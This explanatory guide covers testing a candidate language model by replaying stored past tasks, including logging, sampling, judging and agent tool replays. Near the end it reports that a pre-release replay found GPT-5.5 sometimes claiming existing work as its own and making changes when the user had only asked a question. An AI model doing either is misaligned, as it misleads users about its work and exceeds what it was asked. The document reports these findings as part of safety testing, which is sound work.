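# Testing a Replacement Language Model on Stored Past Tasks Before Switching to It

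## What it means to test a new model on past work

Many companies build products on language models (programs that write text in reply to text) that another company owns and runs. A customer-support product, for example, adds instructions and relevant help articles to each customer's question, sends all of this to a model at a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and shows the customer the reply. Eventually the company has to decide whether to switch to a different model. If it has kept its old questions and answers, it can send those questions to the new model and compare the two sets of answers before showing customers any of the new ones. The *current model* is the one now in use, and the *candidate model* is the one that might replace it.

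Providers often force customers to switch by retiring the old model. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-5 and o3 for shutdown on 11 December 2026, six months after it announced the date. It normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Claude Opus 4.5 is getting exactly 60 days, with notice on 23 November 2026 and retirement on 22 January 2027. Requests to a model fail after its retirement date. Both companies advise customers to test the replacement before switching, and OpenAI suggests running representative requests on both models and comparing outputs, response times and cost.

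Sometimes a company switches by choice because a cheaper or better model has become available. The software company Intercom was spending $250,000 a month on a single summarisation task, according to an episode of the podcast Chain of Thought, and saved nearly all of that money by moving the task to a small open model it had trained further for the task. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, add less obvious reasons from their work at the software firm Verint, such as entering a region where the provider does not offer the current model, or poor results in a new language. They put the cycle of retirement and migration at roughly twelve months. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) and found that prompts and surrounding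 code become tailored to one model's behaviour. A newer model can break them, so one team kept old models running beside the new ones.

### What developers do when a model retires

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on actual migrations. Kim searched GitHub, a site where developers publish code, for commits, which are saved changes to a program, each with a short message describing it. A search for messages that combined the name of a retired model with a word such as "migrate" or "deprecated" returned 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects. Kim then matched the model names to the announcement and shutdown dates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published, and removed commits that moved a program *to* the retired model. That left 5,139 commits, of which 3,933 concerned models already shut down.

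This keyword matching is crude. Two people independently read a sample of 300 matched commits and agreed that only 62% were real migrations away from the model. False matches were more common among commits dated before the shutdown, so the raw estimate that 72% of migrations came after it was too low. Reweighting by the readers' judgments raised the estimate to 82% (95% confidence interval: 79% to 84%).

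The readers' labels support a weaker claim than the study's abstract, which reads this as four in five applications breaking before anyone acted. The readers classed 40% of the real post-shutdown migrations as repairs to a product in use, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and most of the rest as tidying of model lists. Some of the faults were odd. In one application, a breed identifier, the error handling returned the same answer whenever the shut-down model failed to respond, so it reported a golden retriever every time.

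Developers tend to migrate earlier when they get longer notice. When Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on 60 days' notice, 86% of the matched migrations came after shutdown. For OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a full year's notice, the share was 14%. Across commits, Kim estimates that multiplying the notice period by about 2.7 cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly three quarters. That estimate depends heavily on the Assistants API, which is a whole interface rather than a single model. Leaving it requires rewriting code, which may be enough to make people plan ahead. In four retirements with about six months' notice, between 59% and 97% of migrations were still late.

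Few of these developers seem to have measured anything. Only 4.5% of the matched messages mention an evaluation or a regression suite (a set of checks that old functions still work), and 11% of the commits add a line of code that tests or evaluates something. Of the migrations that named a destination, 8% went to a provider other than the one that had retired the model.

Commit data cannot show how much testing took place, however. A developer may have compared two models in a spreadsheet and written only "switch to new model" in the commit message. The data also exclude projects whose messages never name the old model, and the private codebases where most companies keep their products. Interviews and surveys cover some of what is missing. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no fixed set of test tasks with expected outputs and relied on user feedback, monitoring and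 live experiments. The other five had built one, four of them from material they already held, such as logs and support tickets. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products, and 63% reported low confidence in whether model updates improved their products. Both samples are small and neither was recruited at random, but the findings point in the same direction as the commit messages.

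### The test in five steps

Suppose a company uses a model to answer support tickets and is considering a replacement. To test the replacement on past tasks, the company first has to *store* them. Each time the product calls the model, the company saves the request, its context (instructions, earlier messages, help articles), the settings and the answer. This record is called a *logged task*. If the company saves only the customer's question, it cannot later test the replacement under the same conditions as the current model.

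Next the company *draws a sample*, since a busy product logs far more than anyone wants to rerun. In the example used from here on, it takes 400 tickets. The sample is meant to represent ordinary work, unlike the small hand-made test sets that programmers run after every code change. According to hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production* (2025), those sets often hold a hundred or so examples, picked to cover core features, old bugs and known awkward cases.

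The third step, the *replay*, is to run the candidate on the logged tasks while keeping the rest of the system fixed. Fin's *why not just ship it*, an undated account by the makers of Intercom's customer-support agent, describes a larger replay, in which they run a few thousand past conversations through both the production and candidate versions with identical inputs. A reader can then compare two answers to the same customer, which no experiment on live customers allows. Model developers can use the procedure too. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes taking anonymised openings of past conversations, having an unreleased model write the next reply, and checking the replies for misbehaviour.

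The company now has 800 answers to *score*, 400 from each model. Fin recommends starting by reading them, but estimates that this stops being practical somewhere in the hundreds. Beyond that, companies usually use a *judge model*, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. The judge is often a *frontier model*, one of the most capable available at the time. The company gives it either a *reference answer*, which serves as the standard, or a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, often weighted. People may also score a sample of the answers, and the company checks the judge against these *human labels*. In the example, the judge marks each answer as a pass or a fail, and passes 320 of the current model's answers (80%) and 332 of the candidate's (83%).

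Last, the company *decides*. Casey and colleagues give an example of a decision rule. Their product answers questions for call-centre staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month, and its model, Claude 3 Haiku, was about to be retired. They rejected any candidate that was correct measurably less often than Claude 3 Haiku, replied "I don't know" significantly more often, or was significantly slower. They chose the open model Qwen3-32B for most work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite where the product has to process files. Most of their test questions came from a public collection, so the case illustrates scoring and deciding better than it does storing and sampling.

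### Benchmarks, shadow tests and live experiments

Public benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks for comparing models, offer a free alternative to this testing, but they measure performance on other people's tasks. *CoEval* (2026) ranked six models in clinical reasoning, code explanation, legal analysis and mathematics. The model with the best average was the best choice only for legal analysis. Judge models produced the ranking using machine-written tasks, so any faults in their judgments affect it. Casey and colleagues, who corrected their scores against human labels, found a similar problem. On the public question set, Amazon's small Nova Micro model was 1.3 percentage points behind the current model, with a margin of error that included zero. On 51 questions of the kind the company handles, it was 9.3 points behind, and the margin of error excluded zero.

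A benchmark score may also have been measured in a different product. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluating a model from evaluating the whole product, including the interface and the way people work with it. The rest of the product can make a large difference. Lu and colleagues ran one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 94 tasks from seven companies in two commercial coding agents, and it scored 64 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53 in Codex. A replay inside the company's own system captures this kind of effect because the candidate model works with the company's own prompts and tools.

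Replay is an *offline* test, meaning it uses stored data and no user is waiting for the answer. A *shadow test* uses live traffic. The system sends a copy of each incoming request to a hidden second model, and the user gets only the current model's answer. AWS's *Shadow tests* suggests this for a model that has already passed offline checks, when the remaining worry is response time or error rate. A shadow test runs the new model on current questions under current load, which a stored sample cannot provide. But a company can replay the same 400 tickets for every new candidate, starting on the day the model comes out.

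Neither test shows what a customer would do with the candidate's answer. To find out, the company needs an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns some real users to the candidate and the rest to the current model. *PEAR* (2026), a framework from an e-commerce search team, orders these methods by increasing cost: offline replay, shadow traffic, a quick live experiment, and a live experiment large enough to support a decision. A change moves to the next stage only if the evidence shows a statistically significant gain. The first two stages rely on a model's estimate of how users would respond, while the live experiments measure what users did.

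*Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that teams at Spotify roll back about 42% of the experiments they launch to avoid harming secondary measures such as session length or crash rate, and that offline evaluation had not flagged those problems. The figure covers all kinds of product changes, and a judge that scores answers can't measure crash rates, so it doesn't mean that 42% of model switches would fail in the same way. It does suggest that passing offline tests is weak grounds for sending all traffic to a new model.

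Live results also miss some problems. Intercom has held back changes to its support agent, Fin, that clearly raised the share of conversations resolved without a human, because judge models rated its handovers to staff as poor. OpenAI reports that Intercom runs every new OpenAI model through both offline tests and live trials before deploying it.

### From 332 passes to a switch

In the example of the company with 400 tickets, the new model's lead of 332 to 320 comes from one set of old tickets, one rerun and one judge. To justify switching, the company has to assume four further things, any one of which could be false even if the other three are true.

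1. **Past tasks resemble future ones.** The 400 tickets stand in for next month's tickets. If the company launches a product next week, the log contains no questions about it. The old system also shaped what went into the log. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such systems, points out that a replay omits requests that users never submitted because the old system was slow.

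2. **The rerun reproduces real conditions.** The candidate should see what it would have seen in service, down to the help articles as they stood that day. This gets harder once a conversation has more than one turn. If the candidate asks the customer which order the complaint is about, and the current model never asked, the log holds no reply.

3. **The judge measures quality.** The number 332 counts answers that a judge model passed, and the company wants to know how many were good. The two can come apart in either direction. When people at Fin labelled a sample by hand, they found that the judges checking whether the agent followed customers' instructions had been too harsh, and that the company would otherwise have gone on blocking good changes.

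4. **A good score justifies the switch.** Suppose the first three assumptions hold. Twelve extra passes in 400 could still be luck, and as a net figure they can conceal tickets that only the current model got right. The score also leaves out price and speed. Casey and colleagues rejected Claude 3.5 Sonnet although its answers to their in-house questions were correct more often than the current model's, by an estimated 9.9 percentage points. Its median response took 1.89 seconds, against 1.06 for the model it would have replaced.

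## Which past tasks to keep and how to sample them

The test's first assumption, that the 400 tickets resemble next month's, depends on two choices the company makes long before it has a candidate: what to save about each ticket and, later, which saved tickets to rerun.

### What a logged task must contain

On 10 March, a customer of an online shop writes, "Can I still return these?", referring to headphones mentioned two messages earlier. The model's standing instructions forbid it to promise refunds. A search finds the help article on returns, which on that day gives a limit of 30 days, and an order lookup shows that the headphones were delivered on 14 February. The model replies that the customer can send them back until 16 March. To rerun this ticket fairly, the company needs everything in the first column below.

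| What to store | In this ticket | What goes wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full prompt, with earlier messages | The question and the mention of headphones | The candidate has to ask which item the customer means |
| System instructions | No promises of refunds | The candidate promises a refund |
| Retrieved documents, as text | The returns article, with its 30-day limit | A new search fetches April's article, which allows 14 days |
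| Tool definitions, calls and results | The order lookup and the delivery date | A new lookup shows an order that the shop has since refunded |
| Date and time | 10 March | The candidate counts the days up to today |
| Model version | The exact release that replied | Nobody can tell which model the candidate is up against |
| Settings | A cap on the length of replies | The candidate writes longer answers than the product allows |
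| Answer | Returns accepted until 16 March | The company has to rerun the current model, which may have retired |
| Later outcome | The warehouse accepted the headphones | Reviewers have less to check the answer against |

A missing help article is easy to overlook because the replay still runs and the candidate still writes a sensible answer. The candidate reads April's article and answers that the customer's deadline has passed. That is correct according to the article, but a judge that compares it with the stored answer marks it wrong.

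Standard logging software may not save enough. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, has fields for nearly everything in the table. But it advises toolmakers to leave out instructions, messages and answers unless the user switches them on, because this content is often large and sensitive. For retrieved documents, it asks for at least an identifier and a relevance score, so a log can follow the standard and still lack the article's text. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that none of five other formats for recorded model calls keeps enough to resend an agent's requests word for word. Its own recordings, which cover 241,674 model calls, use OpenTelemetry's fields with the content switched on.

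Each stored task needs two entries for the model version, the name the company requested and the name of the model that answered. A company may request "gpt-4" and get its answer from a dated release such as "gpt-4-0613", and OpenTelemetry has a separate field for each name. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a system for auditing agents that also records both, because the model behind a provider's name can change. For the same reason, *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) treats rerunning an old request on a hosted model as a new experiment, not a reproduction. A company that doesn't save the current model's answers can't count on getting the same ones later.

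### What the customer did and what was correct

The log holds the model's answer and sometimes what the customer did next, but the company can't tell from either whether the answer was correct. A customer who never writes back may have been satisfied, or may have given up and phoned. A refund may follow a correct answer or be an apology for a wrong one. The company should store the answer, the customer's next action and any verdict on correctness in separate fields, and leave the verdict empty until someone has checked the answer.

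GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a language-model system that filters false alarms from GitHub's credential scanning. GitHub scans the code that developers publish for passwords, access keys and other credentials, and alerts the developer when it finds something that looks like one. Many of these alerts are false alarms. The log records which alerts developers dismissed or resolved, but these records are unreliable labels for testing the filter, because a developer may close a correct alert after replacing a leaked key, after deciding to accept the risk, or just to unblock other work.

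Suppose developers closed 100 alerts, of which 60 were false alarms and 40 were about real leaked keys that the developers had since replaced. If the company counts every closed alert as a false alarm, a model that suppresses all 100 gets a perfect score while hiding 40 real leaks. A better model that suppresses only the 60 false alarms scores 60%. GitHub advises finding out how each label arose and having people review the important or ambiguous ones.

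GitHub reports that its system cut false alarms by 95% on the offline dataset. It had decided beforehand how far recall (the share of real credentials the system still flags) could fall, and the system stayed within that limit. GitHub doesn't publish the dataset's size or the recall figure, so outsiders can't work out how many real leaks the filter would miss. GitHub treated the 95% result, which doesn't describe live use, as grounds for starting an online experiment.

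Outcomes have another weakness in a replay because they apply only to the current model's answer. If the customer closed the ticket after reading "until 16 March", the company has learned something about that reply, but not what the customer would have done after reading the candidate model's reply.

### Drawing 400 tickets from 100,000

Suppose the company stored 100,000 tickets last month. The simplest way to pick 400 of them is *uniform sampling*, which gives every ticket the same chance. The sample then matches the month's traffic, apart from random variation. The company still has to decide what counts as one item. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sampled user messages uniformly, so a conversation with ten eligible messages had ten chances to appear, instead of the one chance it would have had if whole conversations were sampled.

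Companies often sort tickets by request type, then pick some from each type. If they picked eight tickets from each of 50 types, a type that comes up ten times a month would count as much as one that comes up ten thousand times. *Traffic-weighted sampling* avoids this by drawing from each type in proportion to its volume.

In *stratified sampling*, the company decides in advance how many tickets of each type to include, then draws them at random within each type. If those numbers are proportional to the traffic, the result depends less on which tickets happen to be drawn. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* explains that a score's variance has one part from differences within types and another from differences between them, and that fixing the number from each type removes the second part.

 

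Sampling a fixed number of tasks from each category may make the estimate only slightly more precise. Suppose half the tickets are password resets, with a 95% pass rate, and half are billing disputes, with a 65% pass rate. A uniform sample of 400 estimates the overall pass rate of 80% with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 2.0 percentage points. Taking exactly 200 of each lowers that to 1.9. Pinterest's researchers (2025) report a tenfold cut in the smallest change they could detect, but they also used much larger samples after replacing human labellers with a language model.

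### Oversampling a rare request

Now suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 tickets (1%) ask the company to delete a customer's account and data. A uniform sample of 400 contains about four of them, and roughly one sample in eleven contains one or none. If the candidate handles three of the four correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate on these requests runs from 19% to 99%, so the company learns very little about how reliably the candidate handles them, even though it may care a great deal about getting them right.

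It can instead draw 100 deletion requests and 300 other tickets. Say the results come out as follows.

| | Current model | Candidate model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion requests passed | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Other tickets passed | 240 of 300 | 250 of 300 |
| Plain average | 80.0% | 77.5% |
| Reweighted to real traffic | 80.0% | 83.1% |

The plain average favours the current model, but only because deletion requests make up a quarter of the sample. To undo this, the company weights each ticket by the number of stored tickets it stands for. It drew 100 of 1,000 deletion requests, so each stands for 10, and 300 of the 99,000 others, so each of those stands for 330. The candidate's estimated pass rate is then

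(60 × 10 + 250 × 330) / 100,000 = 83.1%.

Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. It weights each ticket by 1/π, where π is the ticket's probability of entering the sample. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) proves that such an estimate is right on average however the tester divides the sample among the groups, as long as every group supplies at least one item and the draw within each group is random. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which shrinks a large test set by sampling some items more heavily than others, states that the model's input must not depend on which items the tester drew. For support tickets, this means keeping a ticket's earlier messages even when the sample includes only the last one.

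Oversampling makes the candidate's overall score slightly less precise. Its standard error rises from about 1.9 points with a uniform sample to 2.1, because the sample contains fewer ordinary tickets. But the standard error for deletion requests falls from about 24 points to 5. The company knows that the candidate is better on average and probably worse at deletions, so it might switch to the candidate but keep deletion requests with the current model or with staff.

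### Why complaints make a poor sample

Companies often have tickets that somebody already flagged, but testing on those can understate how often a model answers well. Suppose 80% of the current model's answers are good, and customers are twice as likely to flag a bad answer as a good one. Good answers then make up only 67% of the flagged tickets, and collecting more flagged tickets doesn't bring that share closer to 80%.

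Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, showed what happens when a biased sample is analysed as if it were random. They used PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users had rated every response, and drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear. The resulting error persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Kawano and colleagues recommend random sampling with known probabilities, because it is impossible to tell from the labels alone how a sample was selected.

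Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also a biased sample, because happy and unhappy users can leave them at different rates. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated sparse ratings on a public dataset, using GPT-4 scores as the true quality. The plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction, which groups conversations by topic and weights the topics by real traffic, was off by only 4 to 13 points, but it needed rough figures for how often happy and unhappy users leave ratings. Without those figures, similar corrections were off by 22 to 33 points. They also cite a deployed system whose estimated quality rose from 34% to 83% after correction, though that result comes from an earlier publication of the same method.

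Flagged tickets are even worse for comparing two models. If the company tests only on tickets that the current model got wrong, the current model scores zero, so almost any candidate looks like an improvement. OpenAI's researchers compared forecasts from uniformly sampled traffic with forecasts from prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Among kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, forecasts from the uniform sample were right about the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts from the prompts chosen for past misbehavior. Old failures still make good regression checks, but the company should report those results separately.

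### A benchmark built from corporate traffic

Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues describe sampling on a larger scale in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026). Their company, T-Tech, wanted to move more than 200 internal applications from various models to one it had trained itself. To test that model, they built a benchmark from a pool of about 100,000 queries from one month.

Most of the traffic came from templates. An application might send the same instruction thousands of times, changing only the customer's message at the end. A uniform sample matched the traffic almost perfectly but was full of near-copies. Always picking the query least like those already chosen gave a varied sample but badly misrepresented the mix of applications.

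Their solution first masks the parts of each prompt that vary, such as numbers and identifiers, and then groups prompts that are nearly identical after masking. It gives each group a share of the sample proportional to the square root of the group's size. Within each group, it picks the prompts whose masked parts differ most. If there are two groups, one with 10,000 prompts and the other with 100, the square roots are 100 and 10, so the smaller group's share rises from 1% to 9%.

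The resulting sample was about as varied as the variety-first sample and much closer to real traffic. It still lost some representativeness, although Tsymboi and colleagues call theirs the only method they tried that improved coverage without doing so. On a scale where 0 means an identical mix of applications, uniform sampling scored 0.001, their method 0.281 and the variety-first method 0.683. The mix of task types, such as classification and summarisation, stayed close to the original.

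The benchmark is good for finding weaknesses across many applications, but its unweighted average doesn't estimate quality on real traffic. Reweighting the templates to match their shares of that traffic would only partly fix this, because the prompts within each template were chosen for dissimilarity rather than at random, and unusual prompts may be harder than typical ones.

The need to grade answers narrowed two companion benchmarks further. In the instruction-following benchmark, only about a third of the sampled queries contained a requirement that the team could turn into a reliable automatic check. For the tool-calling benchmark, the team matched the sample to traffic by domain, number of tools, dialogue stage and number of steps. Experts then dropped about 28% of the examples because they couldn't agree on the acceptable answers or because the answer was entirely free text. Dropping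 hard-to-grade tasks can leave a sample that no longer matches traffic, even if it did when the company drew it.

T-Tech's model now handles half of the platform's traffic, 116 million requests a month, and few teams have gone back to their old models. That is encouraging, but teams may have kept the new model partly because it is much cheaper to run, so its popularity doesn't show that the benchmark predicted quality well.

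### Requests missing from the log

Suppose the current model can't read photographs, and customers with damaged parcels have learned to phone instead of sending a picture. The log contains almost no tickets with photographs, so the replay doesn't show that the candidate reads them well. When customers start sending photographs after the switch, the new model will be handling a kind of ticket that the company never tested it on.

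Reweighting can't correct for requests that nobody sent, because it only changes how much each ticket already in the sample counts. The size of the effect is hard to judge. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that the choice of model for a task can change what people submit, and OpenAI's researchers warn that past traffic may not match what a more capable model will receive, but neither source measures the effect. A company can look for missing requests in phone records and in tickets that staff handled, and can write artificial examples for the rest. GitHub used artificial examples in this way, to supplement real data.

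A sample of past tasks can also become less representative as usage changes. Tsymboi and colleagues compared the task types in two separate periods and found that information extraction rose from 7.7% to 10.7% of requests, an increase of more than a third. They concluded that the mix was stable because no type's share moved by more than three percentage points. They also report that many small applications appear and disappear before getting enough traffic for an A/B test. Outsiders have little data on such changes over longer periods. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) notes that some published traffic records are only samples, while others leave out details such as user identifiers.

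If only the share of each kind of request has changed, the company can reweight its old results to match. In the deletion example, the candidate's advantage shrinks as deletion requests become more common, and disappears when they reach one ticket in seven. The company can check whether it expects them to grow that much. If new kinds of request have appeared, it needs new tickets. Recent traffic is usually the safer choice, and OpenAI's results tend to support this.

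### Personal data and consent

A log complete enough to rerun past tasks also contains names, addresses and complaints. For live products where privacy or volume is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the ordinary log.

Removing personal data can change the task. If software replaces the order number in the customer's message but leaves the original in the lookup result, the candidate model receives two different order numbers. If it makes the delivery date vague, nobody can check whether 16 March is the right deadline. The company should replace each personal detail with a single invented value wherever it occurs, and shift all the dates in a ticket by the same number of days. It should also check a few altered tickets by hand, since a shifted date can conflict with a holiday offer or a change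 of policy.

Permission to reuse data also limits the sample. OpenAI's study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, all from users who allow the company to use their data to improve models. The researchers excluded temporary chats, traffic from business customers and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files, so they describe their estimates as most representative of this filtered traffic. A support company whose largest clients forbid reuse has the same problem and should state which customers its 400 tickets represent.

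If the candidate or the judge comes from a different provider, replaying past tasks also sends old customer messages to a company that those customers may never have agreed to deal with. T-Tech avoided much of this problem by using only internal work requests and processing them on its own machines. A company that can't do the same has to check its contracts and privacy promises before the first replay. It also has to remove a customer's tickets from the test set when it deletes that customer's data.

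### Keeping test tickets out of training and prompt tuning

If the candidate was trained on the 400 tickets, the test partly measures memory. This is a risk for a company that trains a small model on its own logs. Tsymboi and colleagues kept their test items out of the internal training data, and removed exact copies and prompts built from the same template. Exact matching alone would have missed thousands of prompts that differ only in a name or a number.

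Rewriting a prompt can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose a team tries ten versions of the candidate's instructions on the same 400 tickets, and each has a true pass rate of 80%. If their results varied independently, the best of the ten would score about 83% by luck. That three-point gain is as large as the candidate's whole lead in the running example. In practice the versions would tend to pass and fail the same tickets, which would reduce the inflation but not eliminate it.

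The current model may have had this advantage for longer, because its instructions have probably changed many times in response to complaints, some of which may be among the 400 tickets. For a fair comparison, the company can tune both models' prompts on one set of tickets and keep a second set that nobody looks at until the final test. It should divide the tickets by customer or template, so that near-copies don't end up in both sets, and take the second set from a period after the last change to the current model's instructions.

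## Rerunning the task with only the model changed

A replay is faithful if the candidate receives the input it would have received had it been answering customers that day, and its output passes through the same software. For the headphones ticket, that means supplying everything the company stored on 10 March. Any remaining difference between the two answers comes from the models or from chance. How hard a faithful replay is to arrange depends mostly on how much of the input the current model produced.

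### Single requests

Some companies use a model only to sort incoming tickets by department. How the model sorts one ticket doesn't affect the next, so the stored request is exactly what the candidate would have seen. tianpan.co's *Shadow Replay Punishes the Model That Would Have Changed the Conversation* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, lists spam filtering, one-off translation and content moderation as other tasks of this kind.

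Even a single request can lack part of its context. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) showed that a model can answer the same question differently when it is sent on its own and when it is sent through a logged-in user's session. Chat products may add remembered facts about the user, or the user's search history, to the prompt. If the company's product does this, the log has to include that information as it stood on the day of the request.

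Some differences are due to chance. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) notes that answers can vary slightly even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from word choice, because of how the hardware rounds numbers and groups requests. The company can run each ticket several times with the same setup to see how often the verdict changes.

### Conversations that the current model shaped

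Suppose the current model told the customer that she could return the headphones until 16 March, and she replied, "Great, where do I send them?" The candidate would first have asked whether the headphones were faulty. Her logged reply wouldn't fit that question, and nobody knows what she would have written instead.

The tianpan.co post uses this to object to replaying conversations at all. It describes a team whose candidate won only 47% of comparisons on a week of stored traffic, although the provider's own tests had ranked it clearly above the current model. The post attributes the result to the log. Customers had been replying to the current model, so from the second message onwards the judge was scoring a conversation that never took place. The post gives no further data, and the result may have a more ordinary explanation, since a model can lead on its provider's tests without being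 better at one company's work. But the mechanism is real, and researchers have measured part of its effect.

A common remedy is to cut the log at a customer's message, give the candidate everything up to that point (the *prefix*), and score only its next answer. The candidate then always responds to something a customer really wrote, but it has to continue a conversation that another model began. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models this way. One model wrote every answer in a conversation except the last, and another wrote the last. The paper compared the result with the second model's score when it wrote every answer itself. The tests used 200 conversations with ten questions about a passage, and 200 with new formatting demands added over three turns.

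Of the 72 mixed pairs, 16 showed a statistically significant difference on one set and 18 on the other, compared with about four expected by chance on each. Scores on the questions about a passage moved by up to roughly 4 points. Changes on the formatting tasks ranged from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 13.

GPT-5 nano, a small model, made the 13-point gain when it finished conversations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had begun. A company that wanted to save money by replacing Sonnet with nano on such tasks would therefore see nano do much better in the replay than in conversations it handled from the start. Some of the gain is due to Sonnet's work, because the score also reflects how well the earlier answers met the demands. *CONFETTI* (2025), a test of models that call software functions during a conversation, suggests that a model can also imitate the good earlier answers it reads,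 which inflates its scores on later turns.

Claude Haiku 4.5, however, lost nearly 8 points when it took over from nano. A stored history can therefore help or hurt the candidate, contrary to the prediction in the tianpan.co post that it would favour the current model. The replay is realistic in this respect for conversations already under way at the switch, because the candidate will inherit the current model's answers. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying stored prefixes to prepare for the switch.

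To test a whole conversation, the company needs someone to play the customer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes using simulated users in long conversations about mental health and self-harm, where each user message depends on what the tested model has just written. OpenAI makes these users adversarial, so the results don't estimate how the model does with ordinary users. A support company would need simulated customers about as patient and clear as its real ones, and would have to check that they are.

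*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeatedly improving a chat model for engagement, describes a way to keep the conversation history from favouring either model. Both models answer each message, and the evaluators pick one of the two answers at random to continue the conversation, regardless of which was preferred. A person or a model must still write the next message, because the log contains no reply to the candidate's answer.

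Sometimes the error comes from the judge rather than the history. In *Delta evaluation*, Gurgu and Messikh describe replaying thousands of recent conversations at Ada, a customer-service software company. Their judge's instructions rewarded confidence, so it rated a current version that gave up above a candidate that asked a necessary clarifying question. After finding this, they revised the instructions. In the headphones example, a similar revision would give the candidate credit for asking about the fault, but the company still wouldn't learn whether the customer found the question helpful or annoying.

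### Agents that act on outside systems

If the model can issue refunds and the company replays old tickets with the live payment system connected, it may refund customers twice. OpenAI's researchers point out that an unreleased model with real tools could cause the damage they were trying to forecast. The company therefore has to supply the results of tool calls without using the live system.

| Source of tool results | What the candidate receives | How it can mislead |
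| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded results | The stored result, if it makes the same call as the current model did | The log has no result for a new call |
| Simulated results | A plausible result written by another model | The simulator may invent an order total that the customer never paid |
| Restored copy | The real output of a copy of the system as it stood that day | The copy may lack outside services, such as the courier's tracking page |

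A recorded result can be wrong even when the candidate's call matches one in the log. If the candidate cancels an order and then looks it up, it gets the result recorded for the current model, which shows the order as still active. The candidate may then try to cancel the order again, and a judge would mark that as a mistake.

In *Evaluating LLMs Under Production Parity*, a post on Hugging Face's blog, Ferreira describes a replay that uses recorded results. The system keeps the original prompts, memory, tools and rules for ending a session, and changes only the model that makes each decision. If the candidate model makes the same tool call as in the log, it receives the recorded result; otherwise, it receives a simulated failure. This is safe and repeatable, but it can penalise a candidate for using a different valid method. For example, a model that looks up an order by email address instead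 of order number would get an error that the live system might not have returned.

Ferreira's team started with 106 approved synthetic sessions and selected 20 by hand that had dependable reference behaviour. The team tested eight models and approved GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and Kimi-K2.5. Three others had fairly high overall scores but invented too much information. Repeated runs showed that some of the rejections were statistically unstable, which is unsurprising with 20 sessions. GPT-OSS-120B failed consistently because its output didn't match the format the system expected.

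*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* combined all three sources of results. The study took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.4, and had the newer GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of each. Another model simulated the tools' responses. It could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. When a command needed only the code, the simulator could run it in the copy and return the real output.

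In the realism test, a judge model saw the shared beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid helped by itself, and the gains appeared to add up. OpenAI reports a similar result in the system card, where the judge correctly picked the original 52.5% of the time.

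A convincing tool result can still be wrong. The simulator could return a believable but false order total, the judge could accept it as real, and the candidate would then refund the wrong amount. So it matters that the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions and found rates of misbehaviour similar to those in real use. They sampled only sessions for which they had the complete state of the code. A company whose agent works mainly through outside services would have less state to restore.

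Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI also found through the replay that it was slightly more prone than GPT-5.4 to several kinds of misbehaviour, nearly all of low severity. In some sessions it treated existing work as its own, or started making changes when the user had only asked a question. A test that scored only the text of the final message could miss both behaviours.

### Whether to keep the old prompt

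Companies often adjust their instructions over time to suit one model. Suppose the current model used to write overly long replies, and someone added the line "never write more than three sentences". The candidate follows it so strictly that it leaves out the returns address. The replay changed only the model, so the candidate lost partly because of an instruction it didn't need.

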